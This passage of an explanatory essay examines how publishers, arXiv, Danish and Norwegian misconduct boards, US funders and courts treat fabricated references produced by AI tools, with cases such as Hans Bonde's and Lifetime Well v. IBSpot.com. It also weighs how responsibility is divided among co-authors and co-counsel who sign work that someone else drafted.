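Of Dietterich's two examples, the leftover chatbot remark is stronger evidence than the fake reference. The remark shows that a model wrote the passage and that nobody read it properly, whereas an author may have copied a fake reference from a database without using a model. Dietterich said such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is a sensible rule for a volunteer with little time, but it overstates what one fake reference shows, since most affected papers have only one or two among many real ones.

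The research-integrity scholar Reese Richardson doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule. Thousands of manuscripts a year may contain hallucinated references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursued only a few, other authors would have little reason to worry. The workload has since grown. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. If one in a hundred submissions contained a fabricated reference, section chairs would have had about 400 cases to confirm that month. On October 1, arXiv tightened its limits on how often people can submit, partly to gain time to improve its moderation.

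Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed the ban because science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She said it was aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, and that other authors could appeal. But the rule as announced applies to everyone, and an honest author can easily break it. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, regularly uses AI to polish his writing. After he submitted a paper to a journal, its staff told him that one of his citations did not lead to a source. The discovery "deeply embarrassed" him, according to *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), and prompted the audit. If he had posted that manuscript on arXiv under the new rule, he might have faced a ban.

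Looking up a reference takes a minute, so an author who skips it has been careless even if they meant no harm. That justifies some penalty, but a one-year ban is long for one fake reference, especially for a student who needs to publish in a field where everyone reads arXiv. It would be fairer to give a warning for the first fake reference and a ban for repeated ones or for chatbot remarks left in the text.

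Requiring peer review after the ban does not guarantee that authors will check their references either. Zhao and colleagues traced fabricated references from preprints to journals and found that most remained after peer review.

The joint ban is hardest to justify for co-authors who had nothing to do with the references. Guidelines have long disagreed about whether such co-authors are responsible. According to *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, a statement supported by COPE and the code of the European academies hold all authors equally responsible for misconduct, while the ICMJE guidelines place responsibility on those who committed it. ICMJE's fourth criterion also requires less of authors than arXiv does. It commits them to getting a problem investigated and resolved, which an innocent co-author can do without accepting blame.

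arXiv does protect people whose names someone added without their knowledge, and may refer the culprit to their institution. It could also ask a team of five who handled the references before it suspends all of them, much as it lets a large collaboration find the person at fault. The risk is that a small team would blame its most junior member. Large collaborations have formal procedures for clearing papers, which make it easier to find out what happened.

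### Conference papers

Conferences on language technology are more lenient once they have accepted a paper. Their papers appear in the ACL Anthology, an online archive that lets authors publish corrections. Sakai and colleagues want conferences to encourage voluntary corrections and not punish authors after acceptance, because reviewers accepted the papers for their substantive contributions. They acknowledge that conferences leave correcting references largely to authors, whereas journal editors may do it themselves, and that it is often unclear whether the final version of a conference paper includes the corrections reviewers requested.

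Researchers in this field often also post their conference papers on arXiv. A fabricated reference that calls for a voluntary correction in the conference archive could therefore get all the paper's authors banned from arXiv for a year.

### Retraction or correction

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers with fabricated references identified in the *Lancet* audit, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference and treat the fabrication as research misconduct. They wrote that authors take responsibility for the entire paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their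 references more carefully.

David Resnik would look at how much a fabricated reference matters to the study's results. Topaz agrees and would retract a paper if its conclusions depended on fabricated references. He gave the example of a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fake. He prefers an open correction when only one or two incidental references are fabricated.

According to figures in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 2,564 of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references had one or two, and 246 had at least three. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would therefore lead to about eleven times as many retractions as a rule that applied only to papers with three or more.

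The number of fake references is only a rough guide to how much they matter. One invented study could be the sole support for a drug dose. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, notes that some references effectively serve as data. This is especially true in review articles, which draw their conclusions from other papers. An invented study cited as evidence in a review adds an invented result to that evidence, while the same reference in the introduction to a laboratory paper doesn't affect the experiment. The audit found that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

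Automatic retraction would also punish some authors for the software's mistakes. If the false flags in the audit (9%) are spread evenly, roughly 200 of the 2,810 papers may contain no fabricated reference.

Correction is the better remedy for most of these papers, as long as the notice says the source did not exist. The authors should then find a real source or withdraw the claim. Replacing the reference without disclosing why would repeat what Mike Sethi tried in *Lnu v. Blanche*. Bauchner and Rivara are right that authors need a reason to check. But when publishers ignore nearly every case, acting on more of them would probably do more good than punishing a few more harshly.

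Publishers also disagree with the two editors about misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred. Another publisher, Taylor & Francis, sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if the problem affects more than a small proportion of its references or seriously undermines the paper. Checking before publication lets authors fix honest mistakes before readers rely on them.

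## When an invented reference counts as research misconduct

Renee Hoch disagreed that every fabricated reference is misconduct, saying that misconduct involves intent. Legal definitions are broader, also covering recklessness in the United States and gross negligence in Denmark and Norway. A misconduct finding is still much more serious than a correction, and can bar a researcher from US federal funding for years.

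Misconduct boards have had to decide whether an invented reference counts as "fabrication", a word most researchers associate with faked measurements, whether the researcher was sufficiently at fault, and whether the false reference mattered enough to the research. In Denmark and Norway, an invented reference is misconduct only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

### What the law counts as misconduct

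US researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of biomedical research, must follow Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, by Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, quotes the regulation's definition of research misconduct as "fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism in proposing, performing, or reviewing research" or in reporting the results. The word "proposing" extends the definition to grant applications, so researchers can commit misconduct before doing any research.

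Part 93 defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. An invented reference is not obviously data or a result. The conduct must also depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly; honest error is not misconduct. The latest revision, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), describes recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

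The National Science Foundation (NSF) has its own regulation with much the same requirements. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2023), investigators must show that each requirement is more likely met than not. NSF has since expanded its definition of misconduct. For awards made on or after December 8, 2025, it also covers misconduct that a researcher commits with the help of other people, organizations or tools, including AI, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. A researcher can therefore no longer argue that the model did the fabricating. But the change leaves open whether a reference is data, and NSF must still prove the same degree of fault.

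Denmark's Research Misconduct Act of 2017 defines fabrication as the "undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data", as translated in University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* Fabrication is misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence and the fabrication was of more than minor importance to planning, carrying out or reporting the research. According to the act's preparatory documents, which Denmark's misconduct board cites in a decision (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Afgørelse* (2026)), the Danish definitions follow an American model.

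Norway's Research Ethics Act covers falsification, fabrication, plagiarism and "other serious breaches" of recognized research ethics. It too requires intent or gross negligence. Under Norwegian rules, the facts behind a misconduct finding must be clearly more likely than not, which is a higher standard of proof than the American one.

The difference between gross negligence and recklessness could decide a case about references invented by a chatbot. Suppose a researcher who has never heard that chatbots invent sources pastes ten references from one into a manuscript without opening any of them. A Danish or Norwegian board could find gross negligence from the failure to check alone. American investigators would also have to show that the researcher knew of the risk. Ignorance would therefore be a defense if the investigators believed it, though they may become as skeptical of scientists as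 judges have become of lawyers who make the same claim.

### Eight references in a Danish grant application

In February 2025 the Danish board ruled on a research funding application that contained eight invented references. An AI tool had generated them, and the application did not disclose that the tool had been used. An outside consultancy was responsible for the 20-partner application and for writing its introduction, where all eight references appeared. The board summarizes the case in its annual report, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026).

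The board held that creating and using fictitious references without disclosing it is fabrication, whether in planning, carrying out or reporting research. It also called AI hallucination a known problem. But it judged only the researchers named in the complaint, who had not contributed to the introduction and had no duty to. They had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their institution's guidelines required. The board concluded they had not been grossly negligent, so it found no misconduct and did not need to decide how much the references mattered.

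### Hans Bonde's manuscript

Three months later the board found misconduct in a case involving AI for the first time. The researcher was Hans Bonde, a sports historian who had been a professor at the University of Copenhagen until January 2025. The introduction to a manuscript he had submitted to a journal contained ten invented passages and references, including a work attributed to "John Doe". The journal's editor noticed, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. The public learned his name only in August 2026, when the newspaper Kristeligt Dagblad obtained the board's documents.

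The decision was unanimous, according to B.T.'s *Anerkendt dansk professor brugte falske kilder* (2026). The board repeated that undisclosed fictitious references are fabrication, and added that "data" in the act has a broad meaning. It found that Bonde had been at least grossly negligent, partly because of his long experience as a researcher. He said he had been under severe personal strain, but the board does not normally consider stress when it assesses fault. The board also considered the number and nature of the fabrications, noted that an introduction influences the design of the research, and concluded that the fabrications were not entirely peripheral.

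Bonde admits a mistake but denies misconduct. He told Kristeligt Dagblad that the passages were absurd and so plainly fictitious that they could not have done any harm. Thomas Riis, a law professor who chaired the University of Copenhagen's committee on research practice for several years, rejects that argument. It would make the inventions less important if nobody could be fooled, but it also strengthens the case that Bonde was at fault, because an author should spot an invention that any reader would spot. Reviewers can also miss absurd names, as those at NeurIPS did with the article by "John Smith and Jane Doe".

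### Six references in two Norwegian articles

In March 2026 Norway's national commission on research misconduct overturned a finding against a doctoral candidate in health and social sciences. Another college had warned her university's library about the references in one of her articles. The library found five references in that article, and one in a second article, to works that do not exist. Most were in the introductions.

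The candidate and her supervisor thought the errors had probably arisen while they revised the articles, reordered the references and translated titles. They also suggested that a language-editing firm might have changed the wording. The firm replied that it was careful about altering references and delivered all its edits as tracked changes. The university's integrity committee did not believe the candidate and her supervisor, thought it clearly likely that AI had caused the errors, and found both of them guilty of misconduct. It considered the misconduct more serious because the references named real researchers. The candidate appealed and said she had not used AI.

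In *Uttalelse i klagesak om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser*, the national commission (Granskingsutvalget) concluded that nobody had established how the errors arose, so AI use remains unproven in this case. The commission decided the appeal on the ground that the references had too little effect on the articles to count as misconduct. It still found that the researcher had broken the norms of good citation, though not seriously. Readers could not trace the claims to their sources, and the familiar names might have made those claims look better supported than they were.

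The commission did not need to discuss fault after finding no misconduct, but it did so anyway and called the doctoral student negligent. Five false references in one article had given her several chances to notice a problem. The commission made some allowance for how plausible the references looked, but none for her being a student or combining her doctorate with another job. It did not decide whether her negligence was gross. Granskingsutvalget also ruled in a companion case, 2026/6.

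| Ruling | Was it fabrication? | Fault | Importance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, February 2025: eight references in a grant application | Yes | No intent or gross negligence | Not decided | No misconduct |
| Denmark, May 2025: ten passages with references in Bonde's manuscript | Yes | At least gross negligence | More than minor | Misconduct |
| Norway, March 2026: six references in two published articles | At the outer edge of the term, and not serious enough | Negligence; the commission did not decide whether it was gross | Very limited | Finding overturned |

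### Why Denmark and Norway disagree about introductions

In all three cases, the invented references were wholly or mainly in the introduction. An introduction usually describes what earlier researchers have found and what the new work adds, so the author's own measurements may still be sound even if the references there are false.

The Danish board treats every undisclosed invented reference as fabrication and then decides separately whether it was important. The Norwegian commission considers importance when deciding whether the conduct was serious enough to be misconduct. It distinguishes the central cases of fabrication, in which someone makes up data or information, from borderline cases that are close to sloppiness. It reasoned that a survey of earlier work is not research data as such, so invented references there are usually borderline cases. They are clearly fabrication if they support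 claims that have no basis in real literature or give a distorted picture of what is known.

The commission applied this test by looking at the corrections. These replaced four of the six false references with real sources and deleted the other two, which appeared alongside genuine ones. Only one other word of the text changed. The commission inferred that the false references had hardly affected the account of earlier research.

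Bonde might have lost in Norway too. The Danish board found that both the references and the passages in his introduction were fictitious, so he probably could not have fixed the passages by substituting real sources. The two countries may therefore disagree more about the reasons for deciding such cases than about the outcome.

The Danish board's reason fits Bonde's case badly. His manuscript was an English adaptation of an article he had already published in Danish, so he had presumably designed the study long before a chatbot invented the references. The Norwegian commission gave a better reason, which is that readers use an introduction to judge how new work relates to existing knowledge. An invented introduction can mislead them about that even if it did not influence the study.

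The Norwegian test has a different weakness. It establishes whether a claim can be supported, but not whether the author had support for it when writing. Language models often produce conventional statements about a field, and an author can usually find a real paper that agrees with them. Someone who had read nothing could generate an introduction, wait for a complaint and then look up suitable sources. The test would also seem to excuse an author who deliberately invented a reference for a true and well-known claim, since the commission considers importance before fault. The commission would probably resist that result, because it described the candidate's errors as close to sloppiness, which does not cover deliberate invention.

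Even so, it makes sense to ask what happens to the text when real sources replace the false ones. Both sides can inspect the answer, whereas the Danish board's idea that introductions influence research design could apply to almost any introduction. A board could also ask whether the author can show that they read the real source before publication. A downloaded copy or dated notes would often be enough.

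### Are background references "data"?

Bonde asked Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, for a legal opinion on his case. Nielsen, who took no payment, argues that "data" in the Danish act generally means the material a researcher is studying, such as measurements or historical sources. On this reading, literature that an author cites only as background is not data, so inventing it is not fabrication.

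Riis replies that the act's preparatory documents call for a broad reading of "data" that includes every undisclosed construction. He finds it hard to see why fictitious sources would fall outside it. Another Copenhagen law professor, Morten Rosenmeier, would not comment on Bonde's case, but said that fictitious information can be fabricated data whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Nielsen's reading is closer to how scientists use the word, and it would make it easier for researchers to tell in advance what might end their careers. But if the preparatory documents are as broad as Riis says, the board had good grounds for its decision. The act also has an exception for fabrication of minor importance, so a broad definition need not turn every bad citation into misconduct.

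The disagreement matters only for background references. In a review article, references effectively serve as data, so an invented study would count as misconduct even on the narrow reading. The same is true of an invented letter in a historian's archive.

American researchers could make a similar argument, perhaps with more success. Their regulations use the phrase "data or results", and the Danish documents that Riis relies on have no authority in the United States.

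### Bonde's second request to reopen the case

Bonde first asked the board to reconsider in September 2025. It refused that November because he had presented no new information. *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (University Post, 2026) reports that a year later his lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, submitted a second request based on Nielsen's 36-page opinion. Christoffersen, who is also working without payment, concedes that it contains no new facts, only a fuller legal analysis.

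Besides the argument about data, Christoffersen says in the request that such a grave finding needs a more solid basis and that the mistake was not serious enough to justify it. He also says the board should have considered Bonde's state of mind when he submitted the manuscript. A doctor and a psychologist had provided statements about Bonde's circumstances, and the board handled the case entirely in writing. Christoffersen argues that nobody can judge how negligent a person was without asking how that person was doing at the time, though he does not claim that Bonde was unable to answer for his actions.

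That argument has some force. The board treated Bonde's long career as making the lapse worse, so an illness or crisis could reasonably make it less serious. But the board's usual practice is also understandable, because many researchers work under pressure, and a false source misleads readers just as much whatever the author was going through.

Christoffersen also compares the case with a December 2025 decision. The board found 38 plagiarized passages in a doctoral thesis and at least gross negligence, but no misconduct, because most of the copying was in a background chapter and none was in the author's own analysis. In another plagiarism case that year, nine copied passages were enough for misconduct because some were in the analysis. The board evidently gives more weight to where the copying is than to how much was copied. Bonde's ten passages were all in an introduction, so Nielsen finds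 the outcome inconsistent.

For a background chapter, the view that Bonde's conduct was worse than plagiarism is easier to defend than Christoffersen's view that plagiarism is worse. Copied text credits the wrong person but may describe earlier research accurately. An invented passage with an invented source can give readers false information, and it leaves them no way to check it. The board could therefore treat the two cases differently without contradicting itself, but it would need to explain the difference better than it did in its summary of Bonde's case.

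Bonde's lawyer wants the board to send the case back to the university's practice committee, which handles less serious breaches as "questionable research practice". Of the eleven cases the board decided in 2025, it sent five to the institutions and found misconduct in two. Its secretariat had confirmed receiving Bonde's request by September 2026, and no outcome appears to have become public since. If the board refuses again, Bonde can go to court, where Nielsen expects him to win.

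Riis and Rosenmeier see no need to rewrite the act for AI. Riis points out that Danish law has never set a number of copied words at which plagiarism becomes misconduct, and expects a series of decisions to show where the limit lies for invented references too. He sees a risk that universities will treat the less serious cases differently in the meantime.

### How much the origin of a reference matters

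A board can find that a reference is false without proving that a model invented it, but the origin can matter a great deal for fault. If a translated title went wrong during editing, the author had a real source and handled it badly, whereas an author who took the reference from a chatbot and never looked it up may have had no source at all. In Norway, where the facts must be clearly more likely than not, doubt about the origin helps the researcher.

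Examiners can wrongly conclude that a source was invented. In a Dutch case reported in Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules*, a student's thesis cited three sources that were missing from its bibliography, and the examiners concluded that AI had made them up. The judge searched for them himself and found a relevant academic work by the right author and from the right year for each. He accepted the student's explanation that ChatGPT had garbled the bibliography. The August 2026 ruling concerned exam fraud, not research misconduct, but misconduct boards could use the same simple check.

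Researchers who deny using AI have had mixed results in Sweden. One kept their doctorate but was found guilty of misconduct over a Lund University thesis that the national misconduct board had flagged for AI use (Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*). In September 2026 the board dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, whose book *The AI Paradox* allegedly contained hallucinated references. She denied that any were fabricated and said she had made ordinary editing mistakes, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

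### What NIH can do about an application

NIH can act against an application written with AI without proving misconduct. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* announced a policy that took effect for applications due on September 25, 2025. The agency does not consider an application if AI substantially developed it or any section of it, reasoning that such an application does not contain the applicant's original ideas. Applicants may still use AI in limited ways to save work.

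The same policy limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, because some had been submitting very large numbers, possibly with the help of AI. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024.

A false reference could lead NIH to apply the policy, even though false references are not its main subject. A citation to a nonexistent article suggests that a model wrote the surrounding passage, which may be enough for NIH to ask how much of the application the researcher wrote. The citation does not prove this, since authors also copy false references from each other. The announcement does not define how much AI writing is "substantial", so an applicant who used a model for one paragraph of background cannot be sure whether that counts.

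If NIH detects AI-generated content after making an award, the notice behind its policy allows it to refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service. In the meantime, NIH may disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. In a passage quoted by the University of Maine, NIH also warns that using AI may result in "plagiarism, fabricated citations, or other kinds of research misconduct". Read literally, that sentence classes fabricated citations as misconduct without mentioning fault.

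NIH and ORI staff were more careful in a reminder published in May 2026. They wrote that it "could constitute data fabrication" to present nonexistent, AI-generated references "overtly as real". They gave the same warning about generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way. Altering images with AI without full disclosure may be falsification, and copying substantial text through an AI tool may be plagiarism. Researchers may commit misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI in a way that departs from accepted practice.

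The meaning of "overtly" is unclear. Every reference in a bibliography presents a work as real, so the word may add nothing, or NIH may mean authors who know a source is fake. The reminder doesn't settle this, and as guidance it cannot change the definition in Part 93. It does show that the two offices responsible for these cases are willing to call references data, a classification Nielsen disputes in Denmark.

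The reminder also makes it harder for researchers to claim they did not know of the risk, although, as with lawyers, publicity alone does not prove that a particular researcher knew.

ORI has since issued guidance on AI. According to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, ORI encourages researchers to explain how they used AI tools and says that disclosure may help them defend themselves against some allegations but does not rule out a misconduct finding. The Danish definition, by contrast, covers only "undisclosed" construction. The difference may be small in practice, because a Danish researcher who discloses using ChatGPT has not disclosed that the references are fictitious, and hardly anyone would disclose that.

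### No known American finding

No US misconduct finding over an AI-invented reference appears to be public. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2025 describes four new misconduct investigations and NSF's action on seven earlier ones. The cases concern plagiarism and fabricated or falsified data, and none of the descriptions mentions AI or invented references. NSF does pursue fabrication in grant applications. In one case, the inspector general recommended barring a researcher from federal funding for three years over 28 altered figures in nine proposals.

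It is too early to conclude that American agencies will not act on invented references. NSF's new wording on AI took effect after the period the report covers, and NIH's policy began only days before that period ended. Universities normally investigate first, and a case can take years to reach the funder.

The first misconduct finding may be hard to recognize. JD Supra's *Missing COI Program, Fabricated Outreach, Job, Health Records* explains that NSF's inspector general does not name the researchers or their institutions, whereas ORI publishes both. Universities may also treat a few false references as careless scholarship and deal with them internally.

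### Could false-claims law apply?

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2019, for example, Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations under this law that it had used falsified data in grant applications and progress reports.

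An invented reference in a funded application is a false statement in a request for money, so the law could in principle apply. The government would also have to prove knowledge and materiality. Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove specific intent to defraud. An applicant who had heard of hallucinations but didn't check the references might meet that standard.

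Materiality is the bigger obstacle. A false statement is material if it could naturally influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that minor or insubstantial violations do not meet it. Suppose an application cites 80 works and one of them, in a paragraph on the history of the field, does not exist. Reviewers would almost certainly have given it the same score without that reference. Now suppose an application to test a drug in patients cites an invented trial as the only evidence that the dose is safe. Reviewers could well have rejected that application if they had known the trial was invented.

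The Norwegian commission's test would distinguish between these two applications in much the same way, because the applicant could replace or delete the historical reference but would have no substitute for the missing trial.

The recent NSF settlements suggest another way to establish materiality. One company paid $1.5 million over allegations that it had falsely certified its eligibility for a small-business program when its majority owners were venture capital firms. Two others paid $630,000 and $85,000 because their lead researchers had not disclosed other jobs. All three cases were about whether the company was eligible for the money, not about the quality of the science.

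NIH does not consider applications that AI substantially developed, so the government could similarly argue that it would never have funded such an application if it had known. The invented reference would then be evidence of how the application was written, whether or not it had influenced the reviewers. If a court treated an entire $500,000 grant as the government's loss, the applicant, which is usually the university rather than the researcher who used the chatbot, could owe $1.5 million before penalties.

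This argument is untested, and the government would need to prove that AI had written a substantial part of the application and that the applicant knew or recklessly ignored this. The Supreme Court also said in *Escobar* that a requirement does not become material just because the government calls it a condition of payment. If an agency keeps paying although it knows about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. NIH would therefore weaken any later case if it learned of invented references in funded applications and let the grants continue.

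## Who answers when the drafting was delegated or shared

Under false-claims law, a university could have to pay because one researcher's chatbot invented a reference. When several people work on a document, each can blame another. For example, the drafter may have expected a colleague to check the sources, while the colleague trusted the drafter and their boss had told both to be careful.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organization. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official had helped to cause the outcome and had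 acted willingly.

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) argues that individuals can still be held responsible for failures that many people contributed to. Perhaps no one person caused an oil spill, but an investigator can find out who skipped a safety precaution. Not having foreseen a particular employee's mistake is often a poor excuse for a manager too, because some mistakes are so common that any competent manager takes precautions against them. Filing a chatbot's citations without reading them has become one of those mistakes.

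There are three obvious ways to divide responsibility for a shared document. Everyone who signs it could answer for everything in it, which leaves no gaps but treats the person who used the chatbot and the colleague who trusted them alike. Each person could answer only for their own part, but then nobody may feel responsible for the reference list. Or the supervisor could answer for having a working system of checks, but a supervisor may mistake a written policy for such a system.

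### Lawyers who sign what someone else wrote

A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court for a single case if a member of that court's bar sponsors them. The visitor often writes the briefs, and the sponsor, known as local counsel, signs and files them. This arrangement is in tension with the principle that signers cannot delegate their duty to check, because the client has hired the visiting lawyer to do most of the thinking.

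In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a competitor brought a trademark suit against the online retailer IBSpot.com in Philadelphia. IBSpot's New York lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, had help with a motion from a law clerk at her firm, who used two AI tools from Lexis. Local counsel Jeffrey Goldin signed the motion without reading the cases it cited, and it contained at least eight false or misused citations. Judge Mark Kearney (2026) found that both lawyers had violated Rule 11.

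Kearney penalized Anderson and Goldin differently. Anderson had to pay $4,000 of her own money to a legal charity. Goldin paid nothing, but had to send the ruling to a local association of intellectual property lawyers as a lesson for its members. Kearney gave Goldin credit for accepting responsibility, taking a course on AI and arranging to receive every future draft, with its sources, 48 hours before the deadline. Anderson did not correct the motion even though, on the same day, her opponents had pointed out a false quotation and her staff had caught the clerk using AI in two other cases.

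*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, involved a dispute over legal fees in which each side had an out-of-state lawyer who relied on AI and a local lawyer who did not check the result. Between them, the four lawyers cited six cases that do not exist, and all four learned of the problem from Judge Sharion Aycock.

Aycock found that all four had violated Rule 11 and removed them from the case, so both clients needed new lawyers. She held the two drafters more responsible and found that they had acted in bad faith. She fined them $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her court for two years. She considered the local lawyers careless and ordered them to pay $1,000 each. One of them, Mark McClinton, had not known that his side was filing the briefs. He had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he had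 not read, and she did the same with these.

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. He deserved credit for his candor, but the late delivery is a weaker excuse, because a lawyer who has no time to check a brief can ask for an extension or refuse to sign.

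In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, local counsel also received the drafts on the day of the deadline. He read them in full but did not look up the citations because none had drawn his attention. The judge found that he and four colleagues had violated Rule 11. She sanctioned him and three of the others in proportion to their roles, and released the fifth.

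Ignoring warning signs can cost local counsel far more. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon winery case, the local lawyer, Murphy, had to pay 15% of the fee award, or $14,205.66. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) quotes Judge Clarke conceding that local counsel do not ordinarily have to confirm a visiting lawyer's citations. But Clarke had already told Murphy to help ensure that his side followed the court's rules. Murphy had also developed "serious concerns" about his client and the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi. He asked the state bar about withdrawing, decided to wait until the main briefs were in, and reviewed none of them. Clarke wrote that the bar had surely not advised him to wait without checking.

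Clarke was applying a local rule that requires sponsors to take a meaningful part in the case, while Goldin and McClinton had signed the false briefs themselves. This difference explains the apparent conflict between Clarke's concession and the Pennsylvania and Mississippi rulings.

Co-counsel who sign a document can be fined more than the lawyer who drafted it. Kearney cites *N.Z. v. Fenix*, a California case in which the judge fined the lawyer who had drafted with ChatGPT $3,000 and the co-counsel who signed $10,000. The signing firm normally checked other firms' contributions but skipped the check because of its long, close relationship with the drafter.

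| Case | Drafting or lead lawyer | Lawyer who signed or sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| *Fenix* (California, December 2025) | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| *Lifetime Well* (Pennsylvania, January 2026) | $4,000 | No fine; had to circulate the ruling |
| *Couvrette* (Oregon, fee ruling of March 2026) | $15,500 and 85% of the fee award | 15% of the fee award |
| *Withers* (Mississippi, June 2026) | $2,500 and $3,500; two-year bar | $1,000 each |
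| Delaware federal case (November 2026) | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers | No fine |

In the Rule 11 cases, judges generally hold every signer responsible for the whole document, then consider each person's role when setting penalties. This is sensible because lawyers who could divide the duty to check could each claim that the fake case was in someone else's section. Considering roles at the penalty stage also keeps a lawyer who trusted a colleague from being punished as severely as the colleague who trusted a chatbot.

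### Supervisors and their firms

Anderson argued that she had taken reasonable precautions. She had asked the clerk to "double confirm" all the citations, and the clerk had assured her they were correct. Kearney replied that the duty stays with the lawyer who signs, however the firm divides the work. Asking the clerk was a weak check in any case, because the clerk was the person most likely to have made the mistake. Even after the judge's order, Anderson's firm ran the clerk's explanations of the cases through AI detectors, and she never described reading the cases herself.

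She then fired the clerk. Kearney thought she should have treated the mistake as a lesson, since new lawyers can fairly expect supervision. The clerk bore some blame for concealing the use of AI and vouching for false citations, but beginners are supervised partly because they make such mistakes.

Lawyers who know a lot about AI still need to check what it produces. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case in which Richard Rollo signed a brief with fabricated quotations. Rollo chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and was leading its test of an AI search tool, which he used to help draft the brief. He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The judge fined him $2,500 but decided not to penalize his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney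 $2,500*.

A firm's policy can make things worse for a lawyer who ignores it. Kathryn Williams, the city's lead lawyer in *Withers*, was a partner at a Texas firm that required its lawyers to verify the output of its research software. She hadn't done so, and Aycock treated this as evidence of bad faith. McClinton's two-lawyer firm had no policy. This doesn't show that firms are safer without one, since the policy hurt Williams only because she knew what it required.

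Large firms have the same problem. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologized to a bankruptcy judge in New York for AI-generated errors that opposing lawyers had found in a filing. The firm conceded that its lawyers had not followed its rules on using AI.

Adding more people may not help if each relies on the others. Suppose one careful checker catches 80% of fake citations. Two equally careful checkers whose oversights are independent would miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is also looking, and catches only 40%, together they miss 36%, more than the 20% that one careful checker would miss.

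Thompson suggests naming people in advance to oversee how an organization works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the oversight fails. He concedes that this means "creating more hands", though with more precisely defined duties. A law firm could apply the idea to each filing by naming one person to open every cited case and save a copy for the signer. That person could not assume that someone else had done it. The signer would still have to read the cases, but could quickly see if one was missing.

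### Opposing lawyers and judges

Some judges now expect lawyers to check the briefs they receive from opposing counsel, even though they did not sign them. In a November 2025 ruling in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not noticed his opponent's nonexistent cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that the court considered a basic check of the other side's citations part of a lawyer's job and did not want to be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases. The court did not sanction the lawyer, because he had not cited any himself.

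In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court found the appeal frivolous and fined the lawyer who brought it $10,000. But it refused to award the other side its legal fees, because that side's lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

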